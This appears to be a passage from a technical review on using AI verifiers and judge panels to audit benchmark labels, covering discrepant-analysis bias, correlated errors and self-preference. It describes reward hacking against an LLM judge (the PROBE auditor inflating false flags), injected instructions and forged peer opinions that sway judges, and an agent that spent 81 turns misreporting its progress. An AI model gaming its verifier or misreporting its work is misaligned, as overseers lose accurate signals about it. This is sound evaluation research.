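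The cybersecurity audit had a much lower success rate, partly because it flagged questions far less selectively. Berriche and colleagues flagged a question whenever at least half of the models with readable answers agreed on an answer that differed from the label. The ten models included several small ones, and about 70% of the flags came from one benchmark that consisted almost entirely of analytical questions. Models often make the same mistake on hard questions, so many flags were false alarms.

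GPT-5.4 then ruled on the flags by searching approved sources. Official vulnerability databases and technical standards took precedence over companies' advisories, and the model could return "uncertain" if there wasn't enough evidence. In one confirmed error, the label gave 60 bytes as the length of an internet data packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of content. The technical standard defines the length as the sum of the two, or 52 bytes. Two people checked 50 of the rulings and confirmed 46, so the low success rate is probably real.

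In the summary datasets, counting disputes raised by either model or both, the adjudicators upheld 72 of 78 challenges that reported unsupported content in a summary labelled consistent, but only 28 of 63 that defended a summary labelled unsupported. One explanation is that annotators overlook errors more often than they invent them, and that an error is easy to confirm once someone has quoted it. Similarly, when experts discussed their differences during the re-annotation in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, 69.3% of the changes were from consistent to inconsistent.

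But Atasoy and colleagues' procedure also favoured the models. The two adjudicators were members of the research team. They saw the original label and the models' reasons, and applied their own definitions of unsupported content. If they still disagreed after discussion, the decision went to a majority of five votes, two of which were the models'. When both models opposed the label, one adjudicator's support was then enough to overturn it. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, though the adjudicators initially disagreed on only 12% to 17% of cases.

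Measuring the success rate on a small sample of disputes helps with planning. At the cybersecurity audit's rate, adjudicators would review about four disputes for each label they correct, while at ExpertQA's rate nearly every dispute would lead to a correction. If the rate is very low, raising the threshold for a challenge will save more expert time than recruiting more adjudicators.

### The bias from re-examining only disagreements

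Correcting disputed labels can improve a dataset, but using the corrected labels to score the verifier that disputed them introduces bias. Medical researchers have long known this problem as discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. It arises when researchers use a further test to settle only the cases where a new diagnostic test disagrees with an older one.

The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example in which a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. A definitive test on the other nine matches the new test's result in eight cases. Counting those eight as agreements raises the agreement rate to 219 of 220, or 99.5%.

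Running the definitive test on everyone would show that both tests were wrong about 7 of the 211 people on whom they agreed, so the new test's true accuracy is 212 of 220, or 96.4%. The revised figures are even further off on the measure that matters most to patients, the share of people with the condition whom the new test detects. That share is 98% (45 of 46) in the revised figures, but its true value is 86% (44 of 51).

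This procedure can only raise the new test's score, because a ruling can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but nobody re-examines the agreements. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would improve the apparent result. In this example, coin flips would settle four or five of the nine disputes in the new test's favour and raise agreement to about 98%.

DeepFact-Eval's corrected score on SciFact has the same problem. The verifier matched the original labels on 159 of 188 claims (84.6%), which Huang and colleagues raised to an estimated 178 (94.7%). They credited the verifier with all 12 disputed claims whose abstracts did not support the original labels. Experts who did not know which rationale was whose could resolve only ten of the other 17 disputes, siding with the original label in six and the verifier in four. Huang and colleagues then applied this 40% success rate to all 17, which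 added about seven more claims.

If the verifier is credited only with the four disputes that experts resolved in its favour, plus the 159 agreements, its score is 163 of 188, or 86.7%. The true figure may well lie between 86.7% and 94.7%, but both count all the agreements as correct. If the verifier and the label were both wrong on 5% of those, the 94.7% would fall to about 90%.

The bias can also distort comparisons between verifiers. Suppose two verifiers each err 10% of the time, independently of each other and of the labels, and 5% of 1,000 labels are wrong. Each verifier initially matches 860 labels. Suppose also that only one may challenge labels, and that adjudicators accept 80% of its correct challenges and 17% of its incorrect ones, as the DeepFact experts did. The challenger's score rises from 86% to about 91%, while the other verifier's rises to only about 88%. Most of this gap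 comes from correct labels that the adjudicators changed to match the challenger's mistakes.

The remedy is to check some of the agreements too. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy from the disagreements alone, even with a perfect resolver. If adjudicators rule on every dispute and on a random sample of the agreements, the accuracy estimate is:

accuracy = (agreements × share of sampled agreements that were right + disputes the verifier won) ÷ all items

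In a perfectly representative sample from the FDA's example, 204 of every 211 agreements would be right, which gives (204 + 8) ÷ 220, or 96.4%. The sample has to be large enough to catch rare shared errors. If 3% of agreements are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a one in five chance of missing every error.

Evaluations of medical tests handle such disagreements differently. The *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* investigated the discrepancies and reported the findings, but did not recalculate the test's performance. The *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* retested only discrepant results and reported that agreement on positive cases improved to 95.3%. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that discrepancy analysis is typically not recommended because its estimates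 are biased.

*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) rechecked the cases where models and annotators disagreed and found that the corrections would raise GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%. The researchers called that conclusion premature because they had not checked the cases where the model and the annotators agreed. For *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), people who had not seen the labels adjudicated the disputed items and a control sample on which both AI judges had matched the label. The paper presents the corrected accuracy as a test of how much its conclusions depend on the labels (a sensitivity analysis), not as a new score.

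A similar bias can arise even when a model only chooses which items people relabel. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset for inferring facts about speakers from what they say, oversampled items on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the original labels, and Claude was later tested on the same set. The main annotators did not see Claude's verdicts, the final labels came from human adjudication, and other models were also tested. The paper still advises reading Claude's scores with caution.

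Anyone using audit-then-score should therefore report the verifier's agreement with the original labels as well as its score on the revised ones. Known-answer items provide another check, because challenges do not change their correct verdicts.

### What a challenge should contain

Adjudicators can rule more fairly if they see both rationales in the same format and in random order, without knowing which one supports the incumbent label. The experts who judged the SciFact disputes worked in roughly this way. A complete challenge should contain:

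- The claim in its original context, with the incumbent label, its rationale and the version of the benchmark.
- The proposed verdict, which may be that nobody can decide the item or that both existing answers are wrong.
- The exact words, number or step in dispute, and why correcting it changes the verdict.
- A quotation from each source, with its date and enough detail for the adjudicator to find the passage.
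- The reason for trusting that source over the one behind the incumbent label, for instance because it is the official record.
- The specific fault in the incumbent rationale, such as a source that covers only some cases or newer findings that contradict it.
- The labelling rule that applies, including whether the verdict depends on one document or on everything published.
- The best evidence for keeping the label, including any that the verifier found and discounted.
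- The verifier's confidence, its error rates on similar items and the verdicts of any other models. Maintainers can use these to decide which challenges to hear first, but the adjudicator should not see them before ruling.

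## Shared errors, self-preference and manipulation

When several verifiers contradict the same label, each additional verifier adds little evidence that the label is wrong if it fails on the same items as the others. Voting cannot remove these shared errors. The replacement tests described earlier also cannot detect errors that a model shares with people.

Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 100 of 1,000 incorrect outputs, and a second verifier with the same error rate then checks those 100. If the two make mistakes independently, the second catches 90 and lets 10 through. If they tend to miss the same errors, the second might catch only 54 and let 46 through.

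### Error correlation and effective votes

The phi coefficient measures this overlap. It is the correlation between two verifiers' errors:

phi = (share of items both get wrong − e₁e₂) ÷ √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two verifiers' error rates. Phi is 0 if the errors overlap no more than by chance, and 1 if both verifiers fail on exactly the same items. In the second case above, phi is (0.046 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09 = 0.4.

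For a panel of *k* verifiers, the average phi over all pairs gives the effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average phi)

The denominator is the design effect from the section on sample sizes, with verifiers in place of claims from the same document. If the average phi is 0.4, two verifiers count as 1.4 independent votes, nine count as 2.1, and a hundred count as 2.5. A panel with that correlation cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, however many verifiers it has. The formula describes only how much pooling the votes reduces random error and does not include the members' accuracy.

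### Nine judges worth two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they picked the more plausible of two explanations. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

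| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average phi | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted panel accuracy with independent errors | 94% | 92% | 96% |

A fourth test, in which the models chose the better of two responses, gave 2.0 effective votes. Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the MNLI items, they were wrong on 29 of them, or 9%. More elaborate ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the prediction for independent judges, even when Kohli supplied the correct answers.

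Comparing the panel with the best single judge slightly understates the panel's value, because nobody knew beforehand which judge would be best. It was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. The average judge scored about 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel beat a judge picked at random. A builder with a reference standard can find the best verifier and use it alone. If there is no reference standard, a panel gives some protection against picking a bad verifier.

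The correlations may also be higher than they would be for plain factual claims. A third of the items came from those the annotators disagreed on most, and some of the models' shared "errors" on these items could be reasonable minority readings. But the human annotators faced the same ambiguity, and their effective votes on the same measure were 4.0 to 5.8.

### Errors that grow more alike

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes tend to become more similar as the models become more capable, so better models may not make better panels.

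Accurate models often agree simply because they are both right, so a measure of their similarity has to adjust for accuracy. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The team's measure, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. It follows the formula for Cohen's kappa but sets the expected agreement to what two independent models of the same accuracy would show, so the rise in similarity is not a side effect of rising accuracy. Stronger verifiers make fewer mistakes, but a second verifier is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

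Later work has found large overlaps in errors among newer models too, although it does not settle whether the overlap is still growing. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 accept-or-reject votes from 28 models on claims, mathematical solutions, programs and trivia answers. Asking one model three times and taking the majority had almost no effect because the repeated votes were nearly identical. Models from different families overlapped less, but still substantially. After adjusting for capability and subject, Li and Hai found no clear evidence that two models from the same family share more errors on bad items than two from different families. Buying verifiers from different companies therefore does not guarantee that their errors are independent, so a builder has to measure the overlap on items with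 known verdicts.

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study in which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. The panel of eight agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. Together, the eight reviews still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers identified. That measure does not count problems that only the models raised, so it does not show that their reviews were worse overall.

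### When one more vote can change the result

An extra check can make a panel more accurate even if the number of effective votes stays low. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models judge 3,241 programs, then replaced one model's vote with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. The panel became more accurate, although the number of effective votes hardly changed (−0.04, with a confidence interval that includes zero).

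Both can be true because replacing one of seven votes can reverse only a 4–3 decision. Only 16.2% of the programs had a 4–3 split, and on those the replacement raised accuracy by 11.2 points on average. In one such case, the task was to count the *n*-digit numbers that begin or end in 1. The program used a correct shortcut formula. Four of the seven judges rejected it, one of them after deriving a wrong formula, but running the tests reversed the verdict.

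If each check counts as one vote, a builder who can run only a few extra checks should therefore use them on close votes. But 370 of the panel's 569 errors were on programs where the vote was not close, and one extra vote could not have corrected any of them.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seven judges, majority vote | 82.4% |
| Tests replace a randomly chosen judge | 84.3% |
| Tests replace a judge from the majority side | 85.6% |
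| Tests alone | 87.6% |

The tests did best when they could overrule the whole panel. The comparison favours the tests, because Shu defined a correct program as one that passes the full set of tests, so a partial run could never reject a correct program. The tests were also less accurate on the close votes (81.7%), so some programs were hard for both the judges and the tests. Even so, if a check is more reliable than the panel, it makes little sense to give it one vote in seven.

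### Setting the voting threshold

A panel doesn't have to decide by majority. It can accept an output only when every verifier accepts it, which cuts false acceptances but rejects more good work, or whenever a single one does, which has the opposite effect. The best threshold depends on the costs of the two errors, and Li and Hai choose the one with the lowest loss:

loss = false rejection rate + κ × false acceptance rate

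κ = (share of bad outputs × cost of a false acceptance) ÷ (share of good outputs × cost of a false rejection)

This κ is unrelated to Cohen's kappa. The two error rates are the panel's, so they depend on how much its members' errors overlap, which can differ between good and bad items.

The table assumes three verifiers that each accept 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, with independent mistakes on good outputs. The last column also assumes that all three accept the same tenth of bad outputs and make independent mistakes on the rest.

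| Accept the output if | Good outputs accepted | Bad accepted, independent errors | Bad accepted, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one verifier accepts | 99.9% | 48.8% | 36.8% |
| at least two accept | 97.2% | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| all three accept | 72.9% | 0.8% | 10.1% |

Requiring every verifier to approve an output almost eliminates false acceptances when the verifiers' errors are independent. If they share a blind spot, the rule still rejects more than a quarter of the good outputs but removes few of the bad ones that a majority would accept.

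Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad and a false acceptance does 27 times as much harm as a false rejection, so that κ is 3. A builder who assumes the verifiers err independently would choose unanimity, expecting total harm of 266 units (one unit is the harm of one false rejection) against 306 for a majority vote. With the blind spot, the totals are 517 for unanimity and 379 for a majority vote.

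The blind spot also makes unanimous approval weaker evidence that an output is good. In this example, 1.5% of the outputs that all three verifiers accept are bad, compared with 1.3% of those that exactly two accept. Li and Hai show that this reversal can happen when errors are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones.

They tested their method by estimating error rates and correlations on half of the items and choosing thresholds for the other half. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold by cost while assuming independence lowered the loss to 52.50, and modelling the correlations lowered it to 50.77, so more than four fifths of the improvement came from considering the costs. The correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases, but the new threshold was usually only slightly better. Estimating correlations also takes many items with known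 verdicts, so a builder with a small reference standard should begin with the costs.

Shared errors also limit what a larger panel can achieve. In a simplified version of Li and Hai's model, every verifier is equally accurate and every pair equally correlated, and an unlimited number of them vote by majority. The panel's error rate is then:

limiting error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(accuracy) ÷ √ρ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the scores assumed to underlie the votes. ρ is higher than the phi coefficient, so the two are not interchangeable. Open-weight models from different families had an average ρ of about 0.6. At that correlation, even an infinitely large panel of verifiers that are each 80% accurate would be wrong about 14% of the time.

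### Counting sources instead of votes

Adding verifiers to a vote doesn't help when they all rely on the same evidence. If a producer took a figure from an outdated web page, every verifier that checks the figure against that page will confirm it.

Suppose a page has a 10% chance of being outdated in a way that reverses the verdict, and each verifier has a 5% chance of misreading it. If seven verifiers read the same page and their misreadings are independent, the majority almost never misreads it, but the panel is still wrong about 10% of the time.

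Now suppose only two verifiers check the claim, each using a page with a separate origin. Each is wrong 14% of the time, and they disagree on 24% of claims. If a person settles those disagreements, only about 2.6% of the verdicts on which the verifiers agree are wrong. Two verifiers with separate sources thus leave far fewer errors than seven verifiers sharing one source, although a person has to look at about a quarter of the claims.

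A verifier should count sources by where their information originated, so three news articles based on one press release count as one source. To keep the evidence separate, the verifier should search before it sees the producer's citations and record where each source got its information. Sometimes it can use evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's account, such as a calculation, a database entry or the result of running a program.

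*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures are themselves a model's verdicts, since they come from Claude's reading of the records. The sample also leaves out runs that succeeded because an agent used such evidence, so agents probably ignore it less than 88% of the time.

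Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A second model that read only those reports would have found nothing wrong. But the message log showed the wrong recipient, so a verifier told to search the record for anything that contradicts the agent's current belief would have had a good chance of finding the mistake.

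### Self-preference

A verifier may also be too lenient with its own work or similar work. Earlier studies that Goel and colleagues cite found that language models acting as judges favour their own output. Some popular leaderboards try to avoid this bias by leaving the judge model out of the rankings.

Using a different model as the verifier only partly solves the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, other models' written answers to exam questions. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the answering models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored lower than the Llama model on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% against 51%).

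Goel and colleagues compare this to interviewers who favour candidates like themselves, but shared errors could produce the same pattern without any favouritism. A judge with no answer key checks each answer against its own, so it will mark a wrong answer correct if it makes the same error as the producer. Hiding the producer's identity may reduce a preference for familiar work, but only outside evidence can correct a shared error.

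A builder can test for shared errors or self-preference by giving the verifier wrong outputs from several models, including itself, and comparing the false acceptance rates. Overall acceptance rates are not enough, because one model's work may be better than another's. If a verifier accepts 20% of its own wrong outputs but only 8% of other models', it should not check its own work. The proof system QED had this problem when one model both wrote and checked the proofs.

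### Judges that read each other's opinions

When verifiers discuss their judgments, one verifier's mistake can spread to all the others. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (Shu, 2026) measured this effect on seven models that chose the better of two answers to a question about an image. Each model first judged alone, then again after reading a short statement about the image.

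On the larger of two datasets, judges changed 23.6% of their correct verdicts after reading a wrong statement that another judge had made. They changed 35.4% when the wrong statement was forged, meaning that an outside model wrote it and the experiment presented it as a fellow judge's opinion. The most resistant judge changed about 17% of its correct verdicts after reading forged statements, and the least resistant changed 48%. The forged statements were concise and confident, which may explain why they overturned more verdicts than real mistakes did. It made no measurable difference whether a judge believed a statement was its own or a colleague's, so the content seems to matter more than the supposed author.

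Shu also tested a defence that uses votes the judges cast before reading anything from each other. The system discards a quoted opinion if it conflicts with the majority of the other judges' votes. This blocked 84.9% of the forged statements while discarding 4.9% of the correct real ones, and it cut the net loss of accuracy from 20.3 points to 0.5. However, the defence assumes that the majority is right. If the other judges all miss the same problem, it would discard a correct statement from the one judge who noticed it.

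In the peer-review study that Newsroom America describes, models that read each other's reviews gave more similar ratings, but their ratings did not move closer to the human ones. Nine models then decided, as adjudicators, whether to accept each paper. In one case, after reading only AI reviews, all nine recommended accepting a paper that the conference had rejected. When they read the human reviews of the same paper, most rejected it.

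Overall, the nine adjudicators unanimously contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human ones. The conferences had based their decisions partly on those same human reviews, so anyone who reads them is more likely to reach the same decision. Conferences also reject good papers. The difference therefore doesn't show that AI reviews led the adjudicators to the wrong decision about twice as often. It shows more clearly that nine adjudicators who read the same reviews do not provide nine independent judgments, and that replacing the reviews can reverse the majority.

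Verifiers should record their verdicts before they see any others. If they then discuss the item, the system should keep the verdicts from before and after the discussion and require specific evidence for every change.

### Training a model against its verifier

Developers also use verifiers to train producers, rewarding outputs that the verifier accepts. Training then searches for whatever the verifier accepts, including its mistakes.

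A simplified calculation shows how a rare error can become a producer's most common output if the verifier always accepts it. Suppose 30% of the producer's outputs are correct, and the verifier accepts 95% of those. Another 69% are wrong in ordinary ways, and it accepts 5% of them. The last 1% contain the error it always accepts. Each round of training reweights the three kinds of output in proportion to how often the verifier accepts them.

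| | Start | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that the verifier accepts | 33% | 95% | 99% |
| Outputs that are correct | 30% | 95% | 15% |
| Outputs that exploit the weakness | 1% | 5% | 85% |

The verifier's acceptance rate rises throughout, so it gives no warning that the outputs have got worse.

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) observed a real case in *PROBE*, where they trained a small model to act as an auditor. The model posed as a customer of a flight-booking assistant and earned rewards for conversations in which the assistant broke one of 20 company rules. Fixed programs checked 16 of the rules, and a language model helped judge the other four. One of those four required the assistant to get explicit confirmation before making any change, such as booking a flight.

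During training with a method called GRPO, the number of violations of the confirmation rule that the judge flagged rose from 133 to 302. The team later checked them with a fixed program, which confirmed none. The auditor had become better at producing conversations that the judge misread, while the assistant had become no worse at asking for confirmation. The assistant also had few chances to break the rule. In the final evaluation of 50 conversations, it searched for flights 461 times but held or booked one of them only nine times.

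The judge was a poor verifier from the start. Two annotators labelled 208 of its rulings on the four rules and agreed with each other almost perfectly (kappa 0.985), but the judge matched the annotators on only 39.6% of them (kappa 0.084). None of its flags for the confirmation rule were correct. Comparing its rulings with human labels before training would have revealed this.

The overall result changed little because programs checked most of the rules. The best auditors appeared to have found violations of 12 of the 20 rules. The stricter check reduced this to 11 and did not change their ranking. A second training method, DPO, produced no comparable rise in false flags. DPO uses only which of several attempts scored best and worst, so inflating the score helps less. But Mishra and colleagues report only one trained model for each method, which is too little evidence to conclude that DPO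 is safe.

The size of the reward can also be misleading. A version of the auditor trained with a simpler reward set off 1,914 flags per 100 conversations, compared with 1,176 for the final GRPO version, but it covered one fewer rule. It mostly found the same easy violations repeatedly.

Anyone who trains against a verifier needs a second check that is not part of the reward, preferably one based on a different kind of evidence. If the verifier's scores rise while the second check's results stay flat, the producer is probably exploiting an error in the verifier. Developers should then stop training and have people read the outputs with the highest rewards. They should also measure the verifier's error rates again on the producer's current outputs, because the original rates apply to outputs the producer may no longer make. The second check stays useful only if nobody uses it to choose between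 versions of the producer, because repeated selection is a slow form of training.

### Signs of manipulation

A producer trained in this way may exploit a verifier without anyone intending it, but people can also exploit one deliberately. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of security in systems where models judge other models in *SECURITY IN LLM-AS-A-JUDGE*. Some of the attacks they cover place instructions to the judge in the text it is judging. They also note that ordinary weaknesses, such as favouring an answer because of its position in a list, make verdicts less reliable even without an attack.

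Several signs suggest that an output is influencing the verifier by something other than its merits:

- The output contains text that makes sense only if a grader is reading it, such as remarks about its own quality or how to score it.
- The verdict changes when someone rewords the output without changing its meaning, removes its description of itself, or presents the candidates in a different order.
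- The verifier's reasons repeat the output's assurances and cite nothing that the verifier looked up.
- The output quotes an endorsement or another verifier's opinion that does not appear in the independently recorded votes.
- One producer's acceptance rate rises sharply while its results on known-answer items or program-based checks stay the same.

None of these signs proves intent. An honest report may describe its own methods with confidence, and an unreliable verifier may give different verdicts on the same input. A builder should therefore first measure how often the verdict changes when the output is unaltered. A flagged item should go to a person or to a verifier that sees only the claims and gathers its own evidence. Sending it to another model with the same text and instructions is a weak safeguard, because whatever misled the first verifier may well mislead the second.

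## Letting a model settle disputes and deciding when people must recheck

In audit-then-score, a human expert rules on every dispute between a verifier and an existing label. Huang and colleagues also tested AI agents in this role, using the three that had challenged the experts' labels: SmolAgents, DeepFact-Eval on GPT-4.1 and DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5. Each agent first judged the claims alone, then audited each of the other two, ruling wherever their verdicts differed from its own.

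On the 143 known-answer items, adjudication was more accurate than the audited agent alone in all six pairings. When one version of DeepFact-Eval audited the other, the result was more accurate than either version alone, whichever did the auditing. SmolAgents, which alone got about 73% of the items right, improved on the GPT-5 agent's verdicts when it audited them. Accuracy was about the same when the GPT-5 agent audited SmolAgents.

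Huang and colleagues conclude that the available evidence limits an adjudicator more than its skill at judging does. If so, a better adjudicator would improve the labels only slightly, and larger improvements would require a stronger verifier that finds new evidence.

### Is evidence really the limit?

Reversing the roles is a reasonable test of this because both adjudicators choose between the same two sets of verdicts and reasons. The result is also evidence against a strong bias towards an adjudicator's own verdicts, since such a bias would have kept SmolAgents close to its solo accuracy.

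A debate experiment on a different kind of task fits the same explanation. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of models argue over which of two answers followed an instruction better. GLM-5.1 was right 90.0% of the time alone and 89.7% after debating the much weaker Qwen3-4B. Both models had all the relevant text, so the weaker one had no new evidence to offer. In the DeepFact test, by contrast, each agent ran its own searches, so a weaker agent could find a document that a stronger one had missed. The debate figures are only suggestive, because the program counted any initial verdict it could not read as a vote for the first answer and did not record how often this happened.

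There are also reasons to doubt the conclusion. Two of the three DeepFact agents run on GPT-4.1, so they differ mainly in how they search and probably judge about equally well. Judging skill differs much only in the pairings with GPT-5. Skill clearly mattered for the human adjudicators. After they audited SmolAgents, 28 errors remained, and in 12 of these the expert had ruled against the side that was right.

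The mix of test items is a bigger problem. Of the 143 items, 120 contained an inserted error, so any procedure that rejects more claims will tend to score better. Suppose two agents each catch 75% of the unsupported claims and accept 90% of the supported ones, and their mistakes are independent. An "adjudicator" could reject a claim whenever either agent does, without weighing any evidence.

| | One agent alone | Reject if either rejects |
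|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims caught | 75% | 94% |
| Supported claims accepted | 90% | 81% |
| Accuracy on the known-answer items | 77% | 92% |
| Accuracy on ordinary claims, 27% unsupported | 86% | 84% |

This rule would reproduce both main findings, because it beats each agent on the known-answer items and gives the same result whichever agent is the auditor. But it makes the labels of ordinary claims slightly worse. Accuracy on this set can't show whether the agents weighed the evidence properly, though they may well have. Separate results for the 23 correct items would help, though 23 is a small sample.

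Shared blind spots also limit agents as adjudicators, because two agents that make the same mistake won't disagree on that point. SmolAgents and the first version of DeepFact-Eval use the same model, and both versions of DeepFact-Eval use the same search procedure.

### Comparison with people and with the strongest agent

The experts who audited SmolAgents scored 80.4% on the known-answer items, and 90.9% after auditing all three agents. Their final score is hard to compare with the agent pairings' results because it drew on the experts' own work and three agents' arguments, while each pairing had one round and two sets of evidence.

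The closest thing to a direct comparison is the stricter rule described earlier, which let an AI adjudicator veto the expert's changes and made little difference to accuracy. If the adjudicator had often blocked good corrections, it would probably have hurt accuracy more.

Working alone, DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5 scored 87.2% on the full test set, with labels that its own challenges had helped revise, so this score can't be compared with the experts' 90.9% on known-answer items. In the agent test, which used the same items for both setups, adding a second agent and an adjudication step improved on the GPT-5 agent alone. A team with one strong verifier may therefore gain from adding a weaker one that searches differently. Before the team lets a model make the final ruling on ordinary claims, it should have experts rule independently on a sample of the same disputes.

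The earlier advice to hide other verifiers' verdicts from the adjudicator also applies when the adjudicator is a model. According to *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* (2026), language models often side with the majority even when the minority has better support. The paper's system, AgentAuditor, arranges the agents' reasoning as a tree that branches where they disagree, then looks for the best-justified path instead of counting votes.

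### A label audit without people

Sun and colleagues used models at every stage of an audit of benchmark labels. VeriCUA, their verifier for computer-use agents, judged 814 recorded runs from AndroidWorld, OSWorld and WebArena. Its verdict contradicted the benchmark's label in 81 cases. A model from a different family then judged those 81 runs. It received the instruction, the agent's log and up to ten screenshots, but not the label or VeriCUA's verdict or reasons.

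| | First adjudicator | Second adjudicator |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with VeriCUA | 51 | 34 |
| Agreed with the label | 20 | 17 |
| Unsure | 10 | 30 |
| Agreed with VeriCUA, share of all 81 | 63% | 42% |
| Agreed with VeriCUA, share of decided cases | 72% | 67% |

Sun and colleagues report 63% for the first adjudicator and 34 of 51 for the second, but these figures have different denominators. The table is based on the assumption that the second adjudicator also saw all 81 runs. The paper reports no human check of either set of rulings.

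Hiding the verdicts prevented the adjudicators from deferring to VeriCUA, but they could still make the same mistake because all three models had only the recording, whereas the official checkers had inspected the state of the application. If a document looked finished on screen but the agent had never saved it, the models might all pass a run that was correctly labeled a failure.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the first adjudicator recognises 85% of the labels that are wrong. If it also wrongly sides with VeriCUA on 15% of the labels that are right, its 72% agreement implies that about 81% of the disputed labels are wrong. If it wrongly sides with VeriCUA on half of the right labels instead, the figure is about 62%.

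Rulings like these can greatly change a verifier's apparent accuracy. In a separate test with live access to OSWorld, VeriCUA passed 28 runs that the official checker had failed, a false acceptance rate of 13.9%. Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of the 28 to errors by the checker. Counting those 18 as successes would cut the rate to about 5.5%, but this corrects the checker's labels only where the two disagreed, so it has the bias described earlier.

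The paper suggests using such audits to decide which labels to inspect first, which is a sensible limit. A person checking the 81 runs could start with the 51 where the first adjudicator agreed with VeriCUA, then check the 10 it left undecided and a sample of the other 20.

### When to audit and when to bring the experts back

Huang and colleagues plan to let agents do most of the future adjudication on DeepFact-Bench, with experts checking periodically. Their maintenance procedure is:

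1. Keep the known-answer items hidden, and test each new verifier on them.
2. Start an audit only if the new verifier beats the benchmark's current labels on those items.
3. Let an agent adjudicate the disputes, and release the accepted changes in batches.
4. Bring the experts back once the accumulated changes exceed 5% of the benchmark's verdicts.

The rule in step 2 saves money by ignoring weak challengers. The current labels are correct on 130 of the 143 items, so a challenger needs at least 131. A verifier with a true accuracy of 90%, slightly below that of the labels, would still pass by luck about three times in ten, and a developer who submits several versions gets several chances.

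The rule also fits poorly with the agents' results as auditors, because SmolAgents' weaker work helped improve on the strongest agent's. A verifier that is worse overall may still correctly challenge some wrong labels. Huang and colleagues found that no competing verifier beat DeepFact-Eval on the known-answer items, so they scored all the competitors on the current labels without adjudicating their challenges. A low-effort compromise would be to adjudicate a small random sample of a weaker verifier's challenges and continue only if enough succeed.

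Step 4 guards against gradual drift. If the same kinds of agent keep challenging and adjudicating, the labels may come to reflect their reasoning style and search habits. The known-answer items may miss this drift because they cover only a few kinds of constructed error. For the 621 test claims, the experts would return at the 32nd label change. The last audit round produced 182 disputes, so a similar round would reach that limit by itself if the adjudicator accepted 18% of them.

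Huang and colleagues report no experiment to support the choice of 5%. The count also misses labels that should have changed but did not. The returning experts should therefore check a random sample of unchanged labels as well as the changed ones. Even if they find no mistakes in 32 changed labels, the true error rate among such changes could be about 9%.

The plan is to continue these checks until the labels match the intended verdicts on all known-answer items. That target may be slightly too strict, since the experts rejected one of those verdicts even after seeing the answers.

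Releases still get version numbers and change logs. Storing complete outputs makes it possible to rescore old verifiers on a new version without rerunning them. Running the full GPT-4.1 version of DeepFact-Eval on the test set again would cost about $720, but rescoring its stored verdicts costs almost nothing. A change log should distinguish labels that were always wrong from labels that new research has overturned. Otherwise, rescoring would penalise an old verifier for missing a paper published after it ran.

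### How many disputes to audit

The three audit rounds together took 34.5% of the experts' time, and each needed less work than the one before. The first and last rounds each gained roughly one point of known-answer accuracy per 1% of total expert time, while the second gained about 0.6 points. The last round probably did well because its challenger ran on a much stronger model.

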